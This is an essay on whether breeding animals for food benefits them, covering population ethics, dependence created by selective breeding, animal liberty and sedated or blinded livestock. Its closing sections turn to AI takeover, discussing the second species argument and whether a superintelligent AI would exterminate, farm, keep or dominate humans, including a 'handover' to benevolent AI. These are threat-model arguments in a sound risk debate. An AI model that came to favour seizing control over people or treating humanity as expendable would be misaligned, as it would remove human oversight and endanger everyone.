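The comparison with taxes is weak. A tax dodger leaves other people worse off, but sparing one sheep would not end sheep farming, and even if it did, unborn sheep would lose nothing, because they have no interests. The sheep also never had a chance to refuse the arrangement, as Salt's pig complained.

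Zangwill also answers Salt by arguing that the existence of happy sheep is simply good, like the existence of a healthy baby, whether or not it is good for anyone. This may be true, but it would only show that the world is better off, not that the sheep owe anyone anything. Zangwill writes as if the sheep must repay what they have received, so he needs their existence to be good for them as well. McMahan's account allows that existence can be good for the sheep, but not the inference that they owe their deaths in return for a good life.

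The philosopher David Benatar, who published a reply to Zangwill in 2022, is best known for arguing that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If he is right, never existing would have been better even for the happiest sheep, because the sheep would have avoided pain without being deprived of pleasure.

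Zangwill objects that the number seven also feels no pain, and there is nothing good about that. This is a fair criticism of the idea that the mere absence of pain is good. Benatar's argument also applies to humans, so anyone who thinks it can be good to have a child has reason to doubt it. But critics of meat don't need Benatar's argument, because they can accept that a sheep's life is good for the sheep and still object to killing it.

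In *No, We Don't Owe It To The Animals to Eat Them*, Adrian Kreutz asks whether someone who breeds puppies for firewood may burn them if they have had good lives until then. He argues that the purpose for which someone created a life does not make it right to end it. He also asks why, if life is so valuable, a farmer should cut it short. Zangwill can reply that he never said people should maximise the amount of life, but that reply does not address the puppy example.

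In *Feeding Trolls*, Yannic Kappes (2022) questions whether meat is necessary for people to go on benefiting animals. Farmers could keep hens for eggs and sheep for wool without slaughtering them, and people could keep more pets. Kappes puts 5 per cent of all livestock at about 2 billion animals alive at any time. Keeping a quarter more laying hens worldwide would roughly replace those 2 billion, as would keeping one extra pet for every four humans.

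The change would be harder than it looks from the figures. Hens lay fewer eggs as they age, and about half the chicks that hatch are male, so a farm that never slaughtered birds would feed many that laid nothing. Few people would pay for eggs produced that way. Kappes replies that the question is what people ought to do, not what they would do if meat disappeared tomorrow. This reply defeats the claim that people have a duty to eat meat, because they can choose a kinder way to benefit animals if there is one. But it doesn't refute the more modest claim that well-kept sheep have good lives they would not otherwise have had.

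### What creating an animal entitles its keeper to do

McMahan considers the best case for meat, which he calls benign carnivorism. Under this practice, animals live contentedly and die painlessly, and their keeper replaces them with others that live just as well. He agrees that the practice as a whole is good for these animals but still thinks it is wrong.

He first imagines a similar practice with people. A country limits births to the number of deaths but is short of organs for transplant, so it allows some extra births on condition that doctors painlessly kill the extra people at fifty and give their organs to patients under thirty. The extra people have good lives and would never have existed otherwise. The practice would still clearly be wrong, because people have a right not to be killed, whatever plans others made before they were born.

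McMahan does not think animals have the same right. Most people, he says, would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee painlessly if its organs would save two five-year-old children, but would not allow them to kill one child to save two. So he instead compares the interests at stake when a keeper is about to kill an animal. The animal has an interest in its remaining years, while the people who want to eat it have an interest only in the extra pleasure of eating meat rather than plants. If the animal would feed twenty people once, he argues, a few minutes of slightly greater pleasure for each of them could hardly outweigh several years in which the animal would eat several times a day.

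A steer feeds many more than twenty people, but this probably makes little difference. If it provides 1,000 meals and each takes ten minutes, people get about 170 hours of slightly greater pleasure. A healthy steer slaughtered at two might otherwise have lived more than ten more years. An animal loses less if it would soon have become ill, as many broilers would.

McMahan rejects the keeper's possible reply that the animal would have had nothing without him. He says this is irrelevant by the time the keeper is about to kill it, because the good the animal has already had does not offset the harm of its death. If it did, parents could justify killing their children by saying they were only taking back what they had given.

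McMahan argues that even if a practice as a whole is good for the animals, each part of it need not be acceptable. He compares this to nuclear deterrence. A country might be justified in threatening to destroy an enemy if the threat was likely to prevent an attack. But if the enemy attacked anyway, carrying out the threat would achieve nothing and would be indefensible. Similarly, a good reason to raise a calf may not justify killing it two years later.

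McMahan's argument has a strange consequence. Suppose scientists bred contented animals whose genes made them die suddenly, in good health, at the age when their meat tasted best. Nobody would have to kill them, and no animal with those genes could have lived longer, so McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with eating them. But he also thinks it would be wrong to create people whose genes made them die at fifty so that others could have their organs, though he can't say exactly why. He accepts that this casts some doubt on his view of the animals.

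### Podgorski's defence of the diner

Podgorski agrees that farmers cannot excuse what they do to their animals by saying that the animals owe them their lives. He imagines a culture in which parents love their first two children but have later children only because they enjoy abusing them, and kill those children when they are old enough to fight back. Theodore, a third child, has a life that is still barely worth living. He would not exist without the practice, but once he is born, his parents could stop hurting him, and he can justly complain that they don't.

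Podgorski argues, however, that people who buy meat are in a different position from farmers. A farmer can treat a pig better, or let it live longer, without preventing its existence. A shopper who refuses pork does nothing for pigs already on farms, and only makes farmers less likely to breed another. If that pig's life would have been worth living, Podgorski says, it has a complaint against the farmer but none against the shopper.

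He supports this with another story about Theodore. You are about to buy some chocolate when an infallible oracle tells you that, through a complicated chain of events, the purchase will cause Theodore to be born. He will suffer abuse and die young, but he will be glad to have lived. If you don't buy the chocolate, he will never exist. Podgorski thinks you may buy it, but that you shouldn't if Theodore were going to exist anyway and your purchase would only lead to more abuse.

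Podgorski grants that animals have the same rights as humans and that death is as bad for them. His argument does not defend farmers, and it covers only meat from animals whose lives are worth living, a standard he thinks most existing farms almost certainly fail to meet. He says beef is the best case.

Buying pork also differs from buying the chocolate. A pork buyer pays the farmer for a product that involves killing the pig, and often confining it, whereas the chocolate buyer does not pay for Theodore's suffering, and his parents get none of the money. If someone paid Theodore's parents to have him and abuse him, most people would blame that person, even if Theodore was glad to be alive. Podgorski argues only that buying meat does not wrong the animal by harming it. He leaves open whether buying meat is wrong because it makes the buyer complicit or rewards wrongdoing.

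Podgorski's view also makes it hard to explain why shoppers should choose meat from better farms. Someone who buys beef from a good farm causes different cattle to exist from those a worse farm would have bred, so no individual steer is better off for the choice. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, called this the non-identity problem. Podgorski tentatively accepts that either purchase is permissible if both animals have lives worth living. But a shopper who could just as easily buy from the better farm seems to have some reason to do so, which suggests that individual complaints are not all that matters.

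### Displaced wild animals

In a 2005 paper on what they called the "illogic of the larder", Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argued that eating meat may not increase the number of good lives. Many farm animals probably have lives that are not worth living. Others take up land where wild animals would have lived, and may displace more animals than they add. The resources used to produce animal products could also support many more lives if people used them in other ways.

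The point about land depends on whether wild animals have good lives. Suppose a field can support either one steer with a life worth +6 or 50 small wild animals. If each wild animal's life is worth +0.5, their total is 25, and replacing them with the steer lowers the total by 19. If each is worth −0.5, their total is −25, and replacing them raises it by 31.

Salt was confident that wild lives were good, and quoted the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who believed that most wild animals lived full and happy lives and died quickly. But many wild animals die in infancy, and nobody has reliably measured how good or bad their lives are. *Logic of the larder*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits Carl Shulman with noticing an awkward result for some animal advocates. If most wild lives are bad and a vegan diet leaves room for more wild animals, the diet could increase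 the number of bad lives.

The point about resources has a similar limit. Salt had already observed that land growing grain and fruit can feed far more people than the same land used for cattle. This is a good answer to someone who defends meat because raising animals creates more lives, though the extra human lives are a gain only if they are good too. It doesn't answer someone who says only that a particular herd lives well.

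### When a larger population is a better one

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. On the total view, the better outcome has the greater sum of welfare, while on the average view it has the higher welfare per individual. The table compares three hypothetical populations of pigs, where zero means a life with equal amounts of good and bad.

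| Population | Number of pigs | Value of each life | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and thriving | 1,000 | +50 | +50,000 | +50 |
| Large and barely content | 100,000 | +1 | +100,000 | +1 |
| Large and miserable | 100,000 | −1 | −100,000 | −1 |

On the total view, the 100,000 barely contented pigs are a better outcome than the 1,000 thriving ones. Parfit made the human version of this result famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called it the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, however good the lives in a population are, some much larger population is better even though every life in it is barely worth living. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. According to Kappes, Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that factory farming is morally required because it brings so many animals into existence, which assumes that their lives are good enough to count as a gain.

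On the total view, a new animal can also make up for the loss of another. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this the replaceability argument in *Taking Life* (National Humanities Center, 2011). Over ten years, a farm with room for one pig could keep the same pig or raise twenty in succession for six months each. If every month is equally pleasant and slaughter is painless, total welfare is the same either way. But the twenty pigs each lose nearly all the life they could have had, and the total does not include that as a separate loss.

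The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has other odd results. Adding a contented pig with a life worth +10 to the thriving herd would make things worse, because it would lower the average. Adding miserable pigs can even make things better. If ten pigs have lives worth −10 and a farmer adds ten more with lives worth −2, the average rises from −10 to −6. This is hard to see as an improvement, because there is more suffering and no pig is better off.

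On the total view, a larger population is better only if its total welfare is higher. If new animals don't affect the existing ones, their combined welfare must be above zero, so adding only bad lives always makes things worse. Doubling the number of broilers doubles a benefit if Norwood's score of +3 is right, but doubles a harm if Warren's −6 is. On the average view, a larger population is better only if its average welfare is higher. Adding bad lives can raise it only if the existing lives are on average even worse, and a population in which every life is bad always ranks below one in which every life is good.

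Some philosophers reject both views and hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better or good for someone. Many of them also think that adding happy individuals is neutral, while adding miserable ones is bad. On that view, a farmer who decides not to build a second broiler shed harms no chicken, even if the birds would have lived well in it, but a farmer who builds a shed where the birds live badly harms every bird in it.

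## Autonomy, selective breeding and dependence on the keeper

Pigs in a large herd can have lives well worth living even though their keeper decides which of them mate, where they sleep and what their descendants' bodies are like. Whether such a herd is thriving depends on what, if anything, a pig loses when the keeper makes these decisions.

A keeper can take control of an animal's life by confining it, making it dependent or dominating it. A confined animal, such as a sow in a gestation crate, has no room to act. A dependent animal could not live without its keeper. Domination, as the political philosopher Philip Pettit uses the word, means living under someone else's unchecked will, even a kind one. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) gives the example of a slave whose owner never interferes with her. She is still unfree because he could interfere whenever he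 liked.

An animal can escape confinement, the effects of selective breeding or its keeper's power without escaping the other two. A steer on a large ranch has plenty of room, but its owner can sell or slaughter it at any time. A rescued broiler in a sanctuary can walk about, but it may die young unless someone rations its feed. Welfare laws limit what a farmer may do, but animals have no part in making those laws, and legislators can weaken them.

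### How breeding makes animals dependent

In *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018) describe the modern broiler as unable to live without human intervention. They compared its leg bones with 486 chicken bones from 74 archaeological sites in London. From Roman times until about 1340, London's chickens were roughly the size of red junglefowl. They grew larger between 1340 and 1650, then changed little until 1900. Today a young broiler's leg bones are about three times as wide and twice as long as those of a junglefowl of the same age.

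The broiler also needs a lot of equipment, including an incubator and, for its first week, a shed heated to 32–35°C. In one study that Bennett and colleagues cite, raising the slaughter age from five weeks to nine increased mortality sevenfold. If that figure counts all deaths up to slaughter, a bird was about seven and a half times as likely to die in each of the four extra weeks as in each of the first five.

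Broiler breeders show that such a bird can survive to adulthood, but only if its keeper limits how much it eats, because earlier keepers bred it to have a large appetite. "Cannot live" is therefore slightly too strong. A broiler loose in a forest might grow more slowly because it would find less to eat, but a heavy bird that walks badly would be easy prey.

Broilers also depend on people to sustain their population. Bennett and colleagues report that three companies supply 90 per cent of the world's broiler chicks, and that commercial lines have lost at least half the genetic diversity of ancestral breeds. The companies produce the chicks by crossing separate parent lines, so if they stopped, farmers could not simply breed the same bird from the broilers in their sheds.

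Most commercial turkeys are too broad-breasted to mate, so workers inseminate them, and most Belgian Blue cows need a vet to deliver their calves. Breeding can also change behaviour. Nielsen and colleagues found that selecting male broiler breeders for mating activity had led them to mate so often that they wounded the hens.

Domestication doesn't necessarily make an animal helpless. Domestic pigs have escaped or been set loose in many countries, and their descendants, often mixed with wild boar, do well without a keeper. They find their own food, choose their own mates and raise their own young. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that there are more than 6 million feral pigs in the United States, despite years of trapping and hunting. Many of the piglets die, and people may shoot the adults, so feral pigs are neither safe nor entirely free of human control.

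A pig in a crate belongs to a species that could manage without people. A broiler chicken probably could not, although its ancestors could. Defenders of farming sometimes point out that farm animals would die if farmers released them, which is mostly true of broilers because breeders made them that way. This dependence is a reason to look after the birds that exist now, but it does not justify breeding more of them.

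### How keepers reduce animal numbers

Keepers also decide when a population shrinks. Since 2022, American poultry farms have lost more than 160 million birds to bird flu, mostly through culls. When the virus reaches a farm, the authorities normally require the farmer to kill the whole flock, including birds that are still healthy. A quick cull may spare birds a worse death, because the virus kills most infected chickens within days. Farmers then restock, since people still want eggs and meat.

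Danish mink were not replaced in the same way. In November 2020 Denmark's government ordered farmers to kill all the country's roughly 15 million farmed mink because it feared that a mutated coronavirus spreading among them would make vaccines less effective. It then banned mink farming until the end of 2022, and few farms have reopened. The species can survive without keepers, as American mink that escaped from fur farms live wild across much of Europe, but this did not help the mink in cages.

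Keepers may also kill animals they can no longer sell. In spring 2020, Covid outbreaks closed several large American slaughterhouses. Farmers had nowhere to send their pigs and needed the space for younger ones, so some killed healthy pigs on the farm and disposed of the bodies.

Wild populations crash too, but the number of farm animals depends on how useful they are to people. The number of working horses, for example, fell when tractors replaced them. A breed can multiply for decades and then almost disappear without any change in its health or ability to reproduce, so large numbers are a less secure kind of success for livestock than they look.

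### Whether domestication was a bargain

The American science writer Stephen Budiansky gave a more favourable account of human power over animals in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). He argued that animals gave up their independence for a better chance of surviving, which made domestication a kind of bargain and not simply capture and enslavement. In his account, animals that were less afraid of people came near their settlements, where they found food and some protection from predators, and left more offspring than their warier relatives. Cattle and sheep spread around the world while many of their wild relatives declined.

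The philosopher Clare Palmer objected in a 1997 paper that domestication was nothing like a contract. The parties to a contract must understand its terms, be free to refuse them, and agree to them. No junglefowl could have understood what living near a village would mean for its descendants, let alone agreed to it on their behalf. Domesticated animals also cannot leave if the terms get worse, because fences hold them in and breeding may have made them unfit to live anywhere else.

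Budiansky could reply that he means a bargain only in the evolutionary sense, in which a flower trades nectar for pollination without any actual agreement. But in that sense, a good bargain is one that increases the number of offspring. The comparison can explain why there are so many cattle, but it doesn't show why a particular steer should have to accept its treatment.

His account is also more plausible for the early stages of domestication than for factory farming. A junglefowl that fed near a village could probably return to the forest if life was better there. For more than a thousand years after the Romans arrived in London, the city's chickens were roughly the same size as their wild ancestors. Even if those birds had a fair deal, that does not show that broilers do, because most of the changes to broilers' bodies came after 1950 and they have no forest to return to.

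### Whether animals have an interest in liberty

Palmer's objection shows that animals never agreed to human control, but it does not show that control is bad for them. Cochrane argues that for most animals, control is bad only when it causes some other harm, such as suffering.

Cochrane begins with two human examples. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life but does not know that it is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Cochrane also imagines a woman raised as a slave to want nothing more than to serve her master. Truman is happy and the slave gets what she wants, yet most people think that both would be better off free. Cochrane explains that humans can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Truman and the slave cannot do this while other people control their lives.

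As far as anyone can tell, most animals cannot under any circumstances reflect on whether their desires are worth having. A pig acts on its desires but shows little sign of questioning them. Cochrane compares a child raised from birth to be a gymnast with a horse raised for show-jumping. He argues that imposing a way of life on the child harms her even if the training is pleasant, because she could have chosen another. A well-kept horse could not have chosen another, so it is not harmed in this way. Cochrane allows that great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions, and would ban keeping them as a precaution.

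Cochrane also argues against the view that animals need freedom because it is good for them to live as their species naturally does. He gives the example of a stag that suffers a terrible wound while fighting for territory. Such fighting is natural for stags, but it was not good for this one. Natural behaviour often benefits an animal by giving it pleasure or preventing frustration, but in Cochrane's view it matters only for those effects.

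None of this excuses factory farming. Cochrane writes that animals in cramped cages have a strong interest in being free because confinement makes them suffer. But he concludes that governments could remove the harm by reforming farms, without freeing every animal.

One difficulty is that infants and some severely disabled adults cannot plan their lives either. Cochrane accepts that they too have no interest in liberty for its own sake, but points out that their interests in staying alive and not suffering rule out enslaving them or using them in painful experiments. People also routinely interfere with babies for their own good, such as by putting them in nappies, without thinking this violates their freedom.

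*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* rejects Cochrane's conclusion and argues that any being capable of agency has an interest in being free from interference or domination. Cochrane had anticipated a similar argument and replied that a dog with a loving owner can pursue food, company and exercise without being free, so an animal can exercise its agency under someone else's control.

That is true while the owner stays loving. But a kind farmer may go bankrupt, sell the herd or find that straw has become too expensive. The pigs' comfort then depends on whoever makes the next decision. Even if Cochrane is right that pigs have no interest in liberty for its own sake, they have a strong interest in having someone limit their keeper's power, because everything else they care about is at risk without those limits.

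### Membership for domesticated animals

In *Zoopolis*, the Canadian political philosophers Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that people owe domesticated animals more than good treatment. Humans brought dogs into their society and bred them to depend on people, so they have duties to dogs that they do not have to wolves, although dogs and wolves matter equally in themselves. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that domesticated animals are members of a society shared with humans and should have the rights of citizens.

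In the GBS Schweiz interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka describes domesticated animals as "tyrannized" because humans govern every part of their lives and ignore their interests. As citizens, he says, they would have rights to life and liberty, to social support and to participation. Human power over them could then be legitimate, as a government's power over its citizens can be. In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen similarly want to free animals from human domination without separating them from humans.

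A cow can show which field, companions or people she prefers, and those who know her can respond, even though she cannot vote or debate. *Animal Agora* (Donaldson, 2020) argues that domesticated animals should help shape the world they share with people, rather than only have their interests considered when humans make decisions. On this view, dependent animals can still have agency, just as an old woman who needs help dressing can still choose what to wear.

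In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, the citizenship scholar Bauböck writes that Donaldson and Kymlicka's 2025 book points to animal sanctuaries where people and animals already make some decisions together. The animals would also have a right to leave human society. Bauböck accepts that this can work in a small community where everyone meets face to face, but doubts that it can work for a country. National laws would still determine a sanctuary's powers, and animals could not help make those laws, so they would never be the political equals of humans.

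This is a good objection to calling animals equal citizens, but a weaker one to giving them the rights of members, because children cannot vote either, yet they have a right to life, health care and some say in how they live. The animals would still rely on humans to enforce their rights, so membership would reduce human domination without ending it.

Meeting Donaldson and Kymlicka's standard would also end livestock farming in anything like its present form, because farmers could not slaughter members of their own society. Without income from meat, people could afford to keep far fewer animals, so a pig population that did well by this standard would be much smaller than today's.

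### Animals that do not mind confinement

Cochrane's argument implies that confinement would not harm most animals if it neither caused suffering nor prevented pleasure. Some researchers have proposed achieving this by changing the animals instead of the farms.

In 1985 Ali and Cheng published a study of hens blinded by a natural mutation. Between 20 and 28 weeks of age, these hens laid more eggs than sighted hens, ate less and had less feather damage. The philosopher Paul Thompson made them famous as an ethical puzzle. In *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, he writes that if only the welfare of the individual bird matters, it would be more humane to fill crowded sheds with blind chickens, but almost everyone he asks finds the idea horrendous.

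Blind hens turn out to be a poor solution. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports two later studies of other blind strains. The blind birds had trouble finding food as chicks, walked in circles, bumped into things and spent less time close to other birds. In one of the studies, nearly 30 per cent of chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4 per cent of sighted chicks. Adults blind from hatching spent 8 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21 per cent for sighted hens. The sighted hens in the 1985 study may have suffered unusually severe pecking, which would have made the blind ones look better off than they were.

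Drugs might work better. In *Palliative Farming*, Moen and Devolder (2022) compare factory-farmed animals to patients who are dying in pain. Doctors can give such patients increasing doses of strong drugs because the patients will not live long enough to suffer withdrawal. Broilers also die very young, so farmers could perhaps put painkillers and sedatives in their feed. Moen and Devolder cite a production cost of 0.9 cents for a standard human dose of ibuprofen. Even one full human dose a day would cost less than 40 cents over a broiler's life, and a chicken would presumably need much less.

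Moen and Devolder argue only that the idea deserves research. They accept that people might steal the drugs and that residues might harm the environment, and they want other reforms to continue. They also mention a disputed experiment in which rats in bare cages chose water containing morphine, while rats with space, company and things to explore preferred plain water. If the result is right, the caged rats wanted the drug largely because of how they were housed.

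### What would be missing without suffering

If a drug or a genetic change removed all suffering from a crowded shed, whether the animals were doing well would depend on what welfare is.

If welfare is biological functioning, livestock might be doing badly even if they felt no pain. A painkiller does not straighten a broiler's twisted leg, and without pain the bird might put more weight on a damaged joint and make it worse.

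If welfare consists of feelings, a hen that dozed through her life on sedatives would have no bad experiences, but she might not have many good ones either. She would be close to Yeates's zero point of having no experiences. If welfare means getting what one wants, even the loss of pleasure might not reduce it. Sandøe and colleagues point out that a hen bred without any desire to forage could not have that desire frustrated.

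The natural behaviour account applies less clearly to selective breeding than to drugs. A drugged cow that ignores the removal of her calf is not living as cows do, but an animal that breeders have changed arguably has a different nature. The philosopher Bernard Rollin, who argued that farmers should respect "the pigness of a pig", saw nothing wrong with changing an animal's nature to make it happier, as long as this did not harm others. He cared about the interests an animal has, given its nature. Someone who still objects to breeding blind hens must compare them with sighted hens or junglefowl and explain why the difference matters if it does not matter to the hens.

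In *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze try to explain what would be missing from the life of an animal that had no unpleasant feelings. They imagine Wilbur, a pig that scientists altered as an embryo to prevent such feelings. Wilbur would not be bored, so he would have less reason to explore. He would not miss a companion who died, which would make his friendships shallower. He might also care less about other pigs. In one experiment, rats on an anti-anxiety drug were much less likely to free a trapped rat, although they still opened a similar container to get chocolate. Wilbur also could not object to anything people did to him.

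The last of these losses matters even to someone who cares only about feelings. People learn what is wrong with a farm partly from animals that struggle, limp, bite bars or choose feed with a painkiller in it. If a genetic change removed most of these signs but not quite all of the suffering, the keeper would find it harder to notice the suffering that remained. The keeper would also have more power over the animals, because they would no longer resist.

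Monsó and Hintze agree that Wilbur would be better off than pigs on today's factory farms, but they object that he could never have as good a life as an ordinary pig on a much better farm. So a drug could be worth giving to broilers that will live in crowded sheds regardless, and still be a bad substitute for better sheds and healthier breeds.

### Beings who plan their own lives

A being that makes plans could be missing much more than one that does not, even if both are content. If a kidnapper drugs a medical student so that she is content to spend the rest of her life in a comfortable room, she does not suffer, but she will never become a doctor and cannot decide to do something else instead. A pig given the same drug may lose pleasures and companions, but it has no career or ambitions to lose. This is why Cochrane can say that a contented slave is badly off without saying the same of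 a contented dog.

Breeding is a harder case than drugging. Suppose a keeper bred humans who could enjoy food and company but could never form a plan. On Cochrane's account, these people would have no interest in liberty for its own sake, so keeping them comfortably confined would not in itself harm them. They also could not complain that the keeper had taken away their ability to plan, since they never had it and would not otherwise have existed.

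Most people would still think the keeper had done something terrible. One explanation is that liberty matters to more beings than Cochrane allows, probably including pigs. Another is that the wrong lies in the keeper's character and not in any harm to the people he bred. Thompson suggests that many people object to blind chickens for the second reason, because an industry that would blind its birds to protect its profits seems willing to do anything to them.

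## What livestock suggest about humans under more powerful AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI fear that it could one day keep humans the way humans keep livestock. Their case, known as the second species argument, is that AI more capable than humans could come to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. AI Impacts breaks the argument into three steps.

1. Humans prevail over other animals, for instance when both want the same land, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
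2. If another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will no longer control the future, which will then lose most of its value.
3. AI will be that species.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the survival of gorillas now depends on humans. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in 2020 that humanity might become the second most powerful species on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith often uses the argument when he has two sentences to explain AI risk, though he calls it "very far from airtight logic".

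Intelligence alone isn't enough for one group to dominate another. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them. Calculators are also better at arithmetic than any person, yet they have no power over people. Humans gained power through particular skills, such as planning, making tools and cooperating in large groups. AI would need similar skills to dominate humans, and developers are trying to build AI that has them.

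Human power may also come less from individual brains than from culture, the knowledge people store and pass on. A person alone in a forest poses little threat to bears. This objection changes the explanation for human power more than the conclusion about AI, because AI systems learn from what people have written, and a developer can copy a trained system thousands of times.

The second step, from losing control to losing most of what is valuable, has a bigger gap. If AI had the same goals as people, people might lose control and still get a good future. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect AI's goals to differ from ours. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, offered one in Toronto in November 2026, when he said that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are two very different things (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

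### The livestock reply

Someone less worried can accept the comparison with animals and draw a happier conclusion from it.

1. Humans dominate chickens and cattle.
2. Chickens and cattle are thriving.
3. So a dominated species can thrive.
4. So humans might thrive under AI.

The second step is true if thriving means having a large population, since there are roughly 24 billion chickens and 1.5 billion cattle. But people who hope humans will thrive under AI want humans to have good lives and some say in how they live them. Few would be comforted if AI raised the human population to 80 billion but slaughtered everyone at 15.

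The argument works only if "thriving" means persisting in large numbers throughout, and its conclusion is then just that there might be a lot of humans. If "thriving" means having good welfare, the claim that livestock are thriving is plausible for many beef cattle, doubtful for broilers and false for caged hens. If it means running one's own life, the claim is false for nearly every farmed animal.

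That conclusion still matters because it refutes the claim that a more powerful species always wipes out a weaker one, and many people would prefer a future with humans to one without. But according to the second species argument, humans will lose control, and cattle fit that prediction rather well because they have lost control almost completely.

The reply also relies on examples chosen after their outcomes were known. Humans also dominated the aurochs, which went extinct, and hunted whales until their numbers collapsed. Cattle should reassure us only if we have a reason to think that humans would end up like them and not like the aurochs.

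### Use, care and the fall of the horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are researchers who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies rush to build it. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they argue that humans would survive only if they stayed useful to the AI or if the AI cared about them in particular. Cattle meet the first condition because people want beef and milk. Horses used to meet it because people needed them for transport and farm work.

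Yudkowsky and Soares write that the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910. American records support them. Time magazine reported in the 1920s that the country had 23.0 million horses in 1910 and 21.5 million in 1920. Almost all of that decline happened off farms, where the number of horses dropped from 3.2 million to 1.7 million as motor vehicles spread. The number of farm horses held steady for a while, then fell after tractors arrived.

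The combined number of horses and mules on US farms fell by about 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The decline sped up, with numbers falling by 44 per cent in the twenty years to 1940, 46 per cent in the next ten years and 57 per cent in the eight years after that. One study in the American South had found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

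Slaughter accounts for only part of the fall in horse numbers, though Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "massive upsurge in death". Between 1948 and 1958, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 2.7 million horses and mules for animal food, equal to about 40 per cent of the decline. Much of the rest was probably due to farmers letting old animals die without breeding replacements. The Department of Agriculture was already urging farmers to breed more mares in the 1920s.

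For humans, it would matter a great deal whether a population shrank because people had few children or because something killed them, although a graph of the numbers could look the same in both cases.

The surviving horses also show that care can sustain a population after it stops being useful. Many Americans still keep horses because they are fond of them or enjoy riding. Yudkowsky and Soares grant this but suspect there would be far fewer horses if people could buy an artificial one that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. Such a substitute may win over owners who like what horses provide, but not those who love a particular horse.

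### Why AI might not want to farm humans

People who picture AI farming humans have to assume that the AI could control billions of people but couldn't build anything that does their job better. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep humans as a source of power. A resting human body gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food directly.

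Human labour has similar drawbacks. A broiler is ready for sale at six weeks, but a person takes about twenty years to raise and train. Once an AI system has learned a job, its owner can make more copies for the price of the computers they run on.

Soares applies this reasoning to cattle in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that people haven't replaced cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good, cheap beef, the cattle population may collapse too. A very capable AI might quickly become able to turn the materials in humans into something more useful to it.

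A more powerful AI might still need people for a while. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* argues that an AI that killed everyone would soon break down, because nobody would pay the server bills, replace broken fans or stop squirrels chewing through the cables. Attempts at extermination would also provoke sabotage and guerrilla warfare. On this argument, AI would instead reward human allies and make people dependent on it, much as humans turned wolves into dogs.

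This is a good reason to expect AI to need human physical labor for a time, but only until robots can do the repairs. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to control robots well enough by next year to fold laundry at about human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). On that forecast, humans might stay useful for more than a decade. If AI improves much faster, they could stay useful for only a few years.

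The livestock reply relies on usefulness, the less durable of the two reasons for keeping a population. People raise so many chickens because nothing yet replaces chicken meat, but AI is a technology for replacing people.

### Four outcomes for humans

If AI became more powerful than humans, at least four outcomes would be possible. The table below groups them by why humans still exist, if they do. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes some of the same distinctions. It separates extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. It counts the first three as forms of destruction, but not the loss of control.

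| Outcome | Closest animal parallel | Numbers | Welfare | Control over their lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Aurochs | None | None | None |
| Kept for use | Broilers, working horses | As many as the AI can use | Whatever the work requires | Almost none |
| Kept out of care | Pets | As many as the AI wants | Good, if the AI understands what is good for people | As much as the AI allows |
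| Survival without control | Pigeons in a city | As many as can support themselves | Anything from good to dreadful | Some in private life, none over the world |

In the last outcome, the AI neither needs nor loves humans. They survive because it has no reason to clear them away, or because some law or habit still protects what they own. City pigeons live like this. Nobody farms them and few people are fond of them, but they find food, choose mates and raise chicks. They lose their nesting place if someone redevelops the building.

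If a powerful AI kept humans because it cared about them, they would live under domination in Pettit's sense, however kind the AI was, with no way to take the power back if it changed. Even so, being kept for this reason sounds best, and some people in AI already hope for it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a vision called "handover", in which people entrust the future to a benevolent AI and live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct. An employee of a big AI company told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and how most of humanity could be said to have agreed to it.

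Care can also cause harm. People love bulldogs, and have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. An AI could be fond of something about humans, such as their laughter or gratitude, and reshape them to produce more of it.

Even a fairly kind AI might not keep humanity going for long. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines a gradual transition to somewhat friendly superintelligence and still guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later. Some might die, while others might have their minds copied onto computers, perhaps without fully choosing it. Outcomes can also change over time, as they did for horses, whose population mostly disappeared as they went from being useful to being loved.

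### Losing control without an enemy

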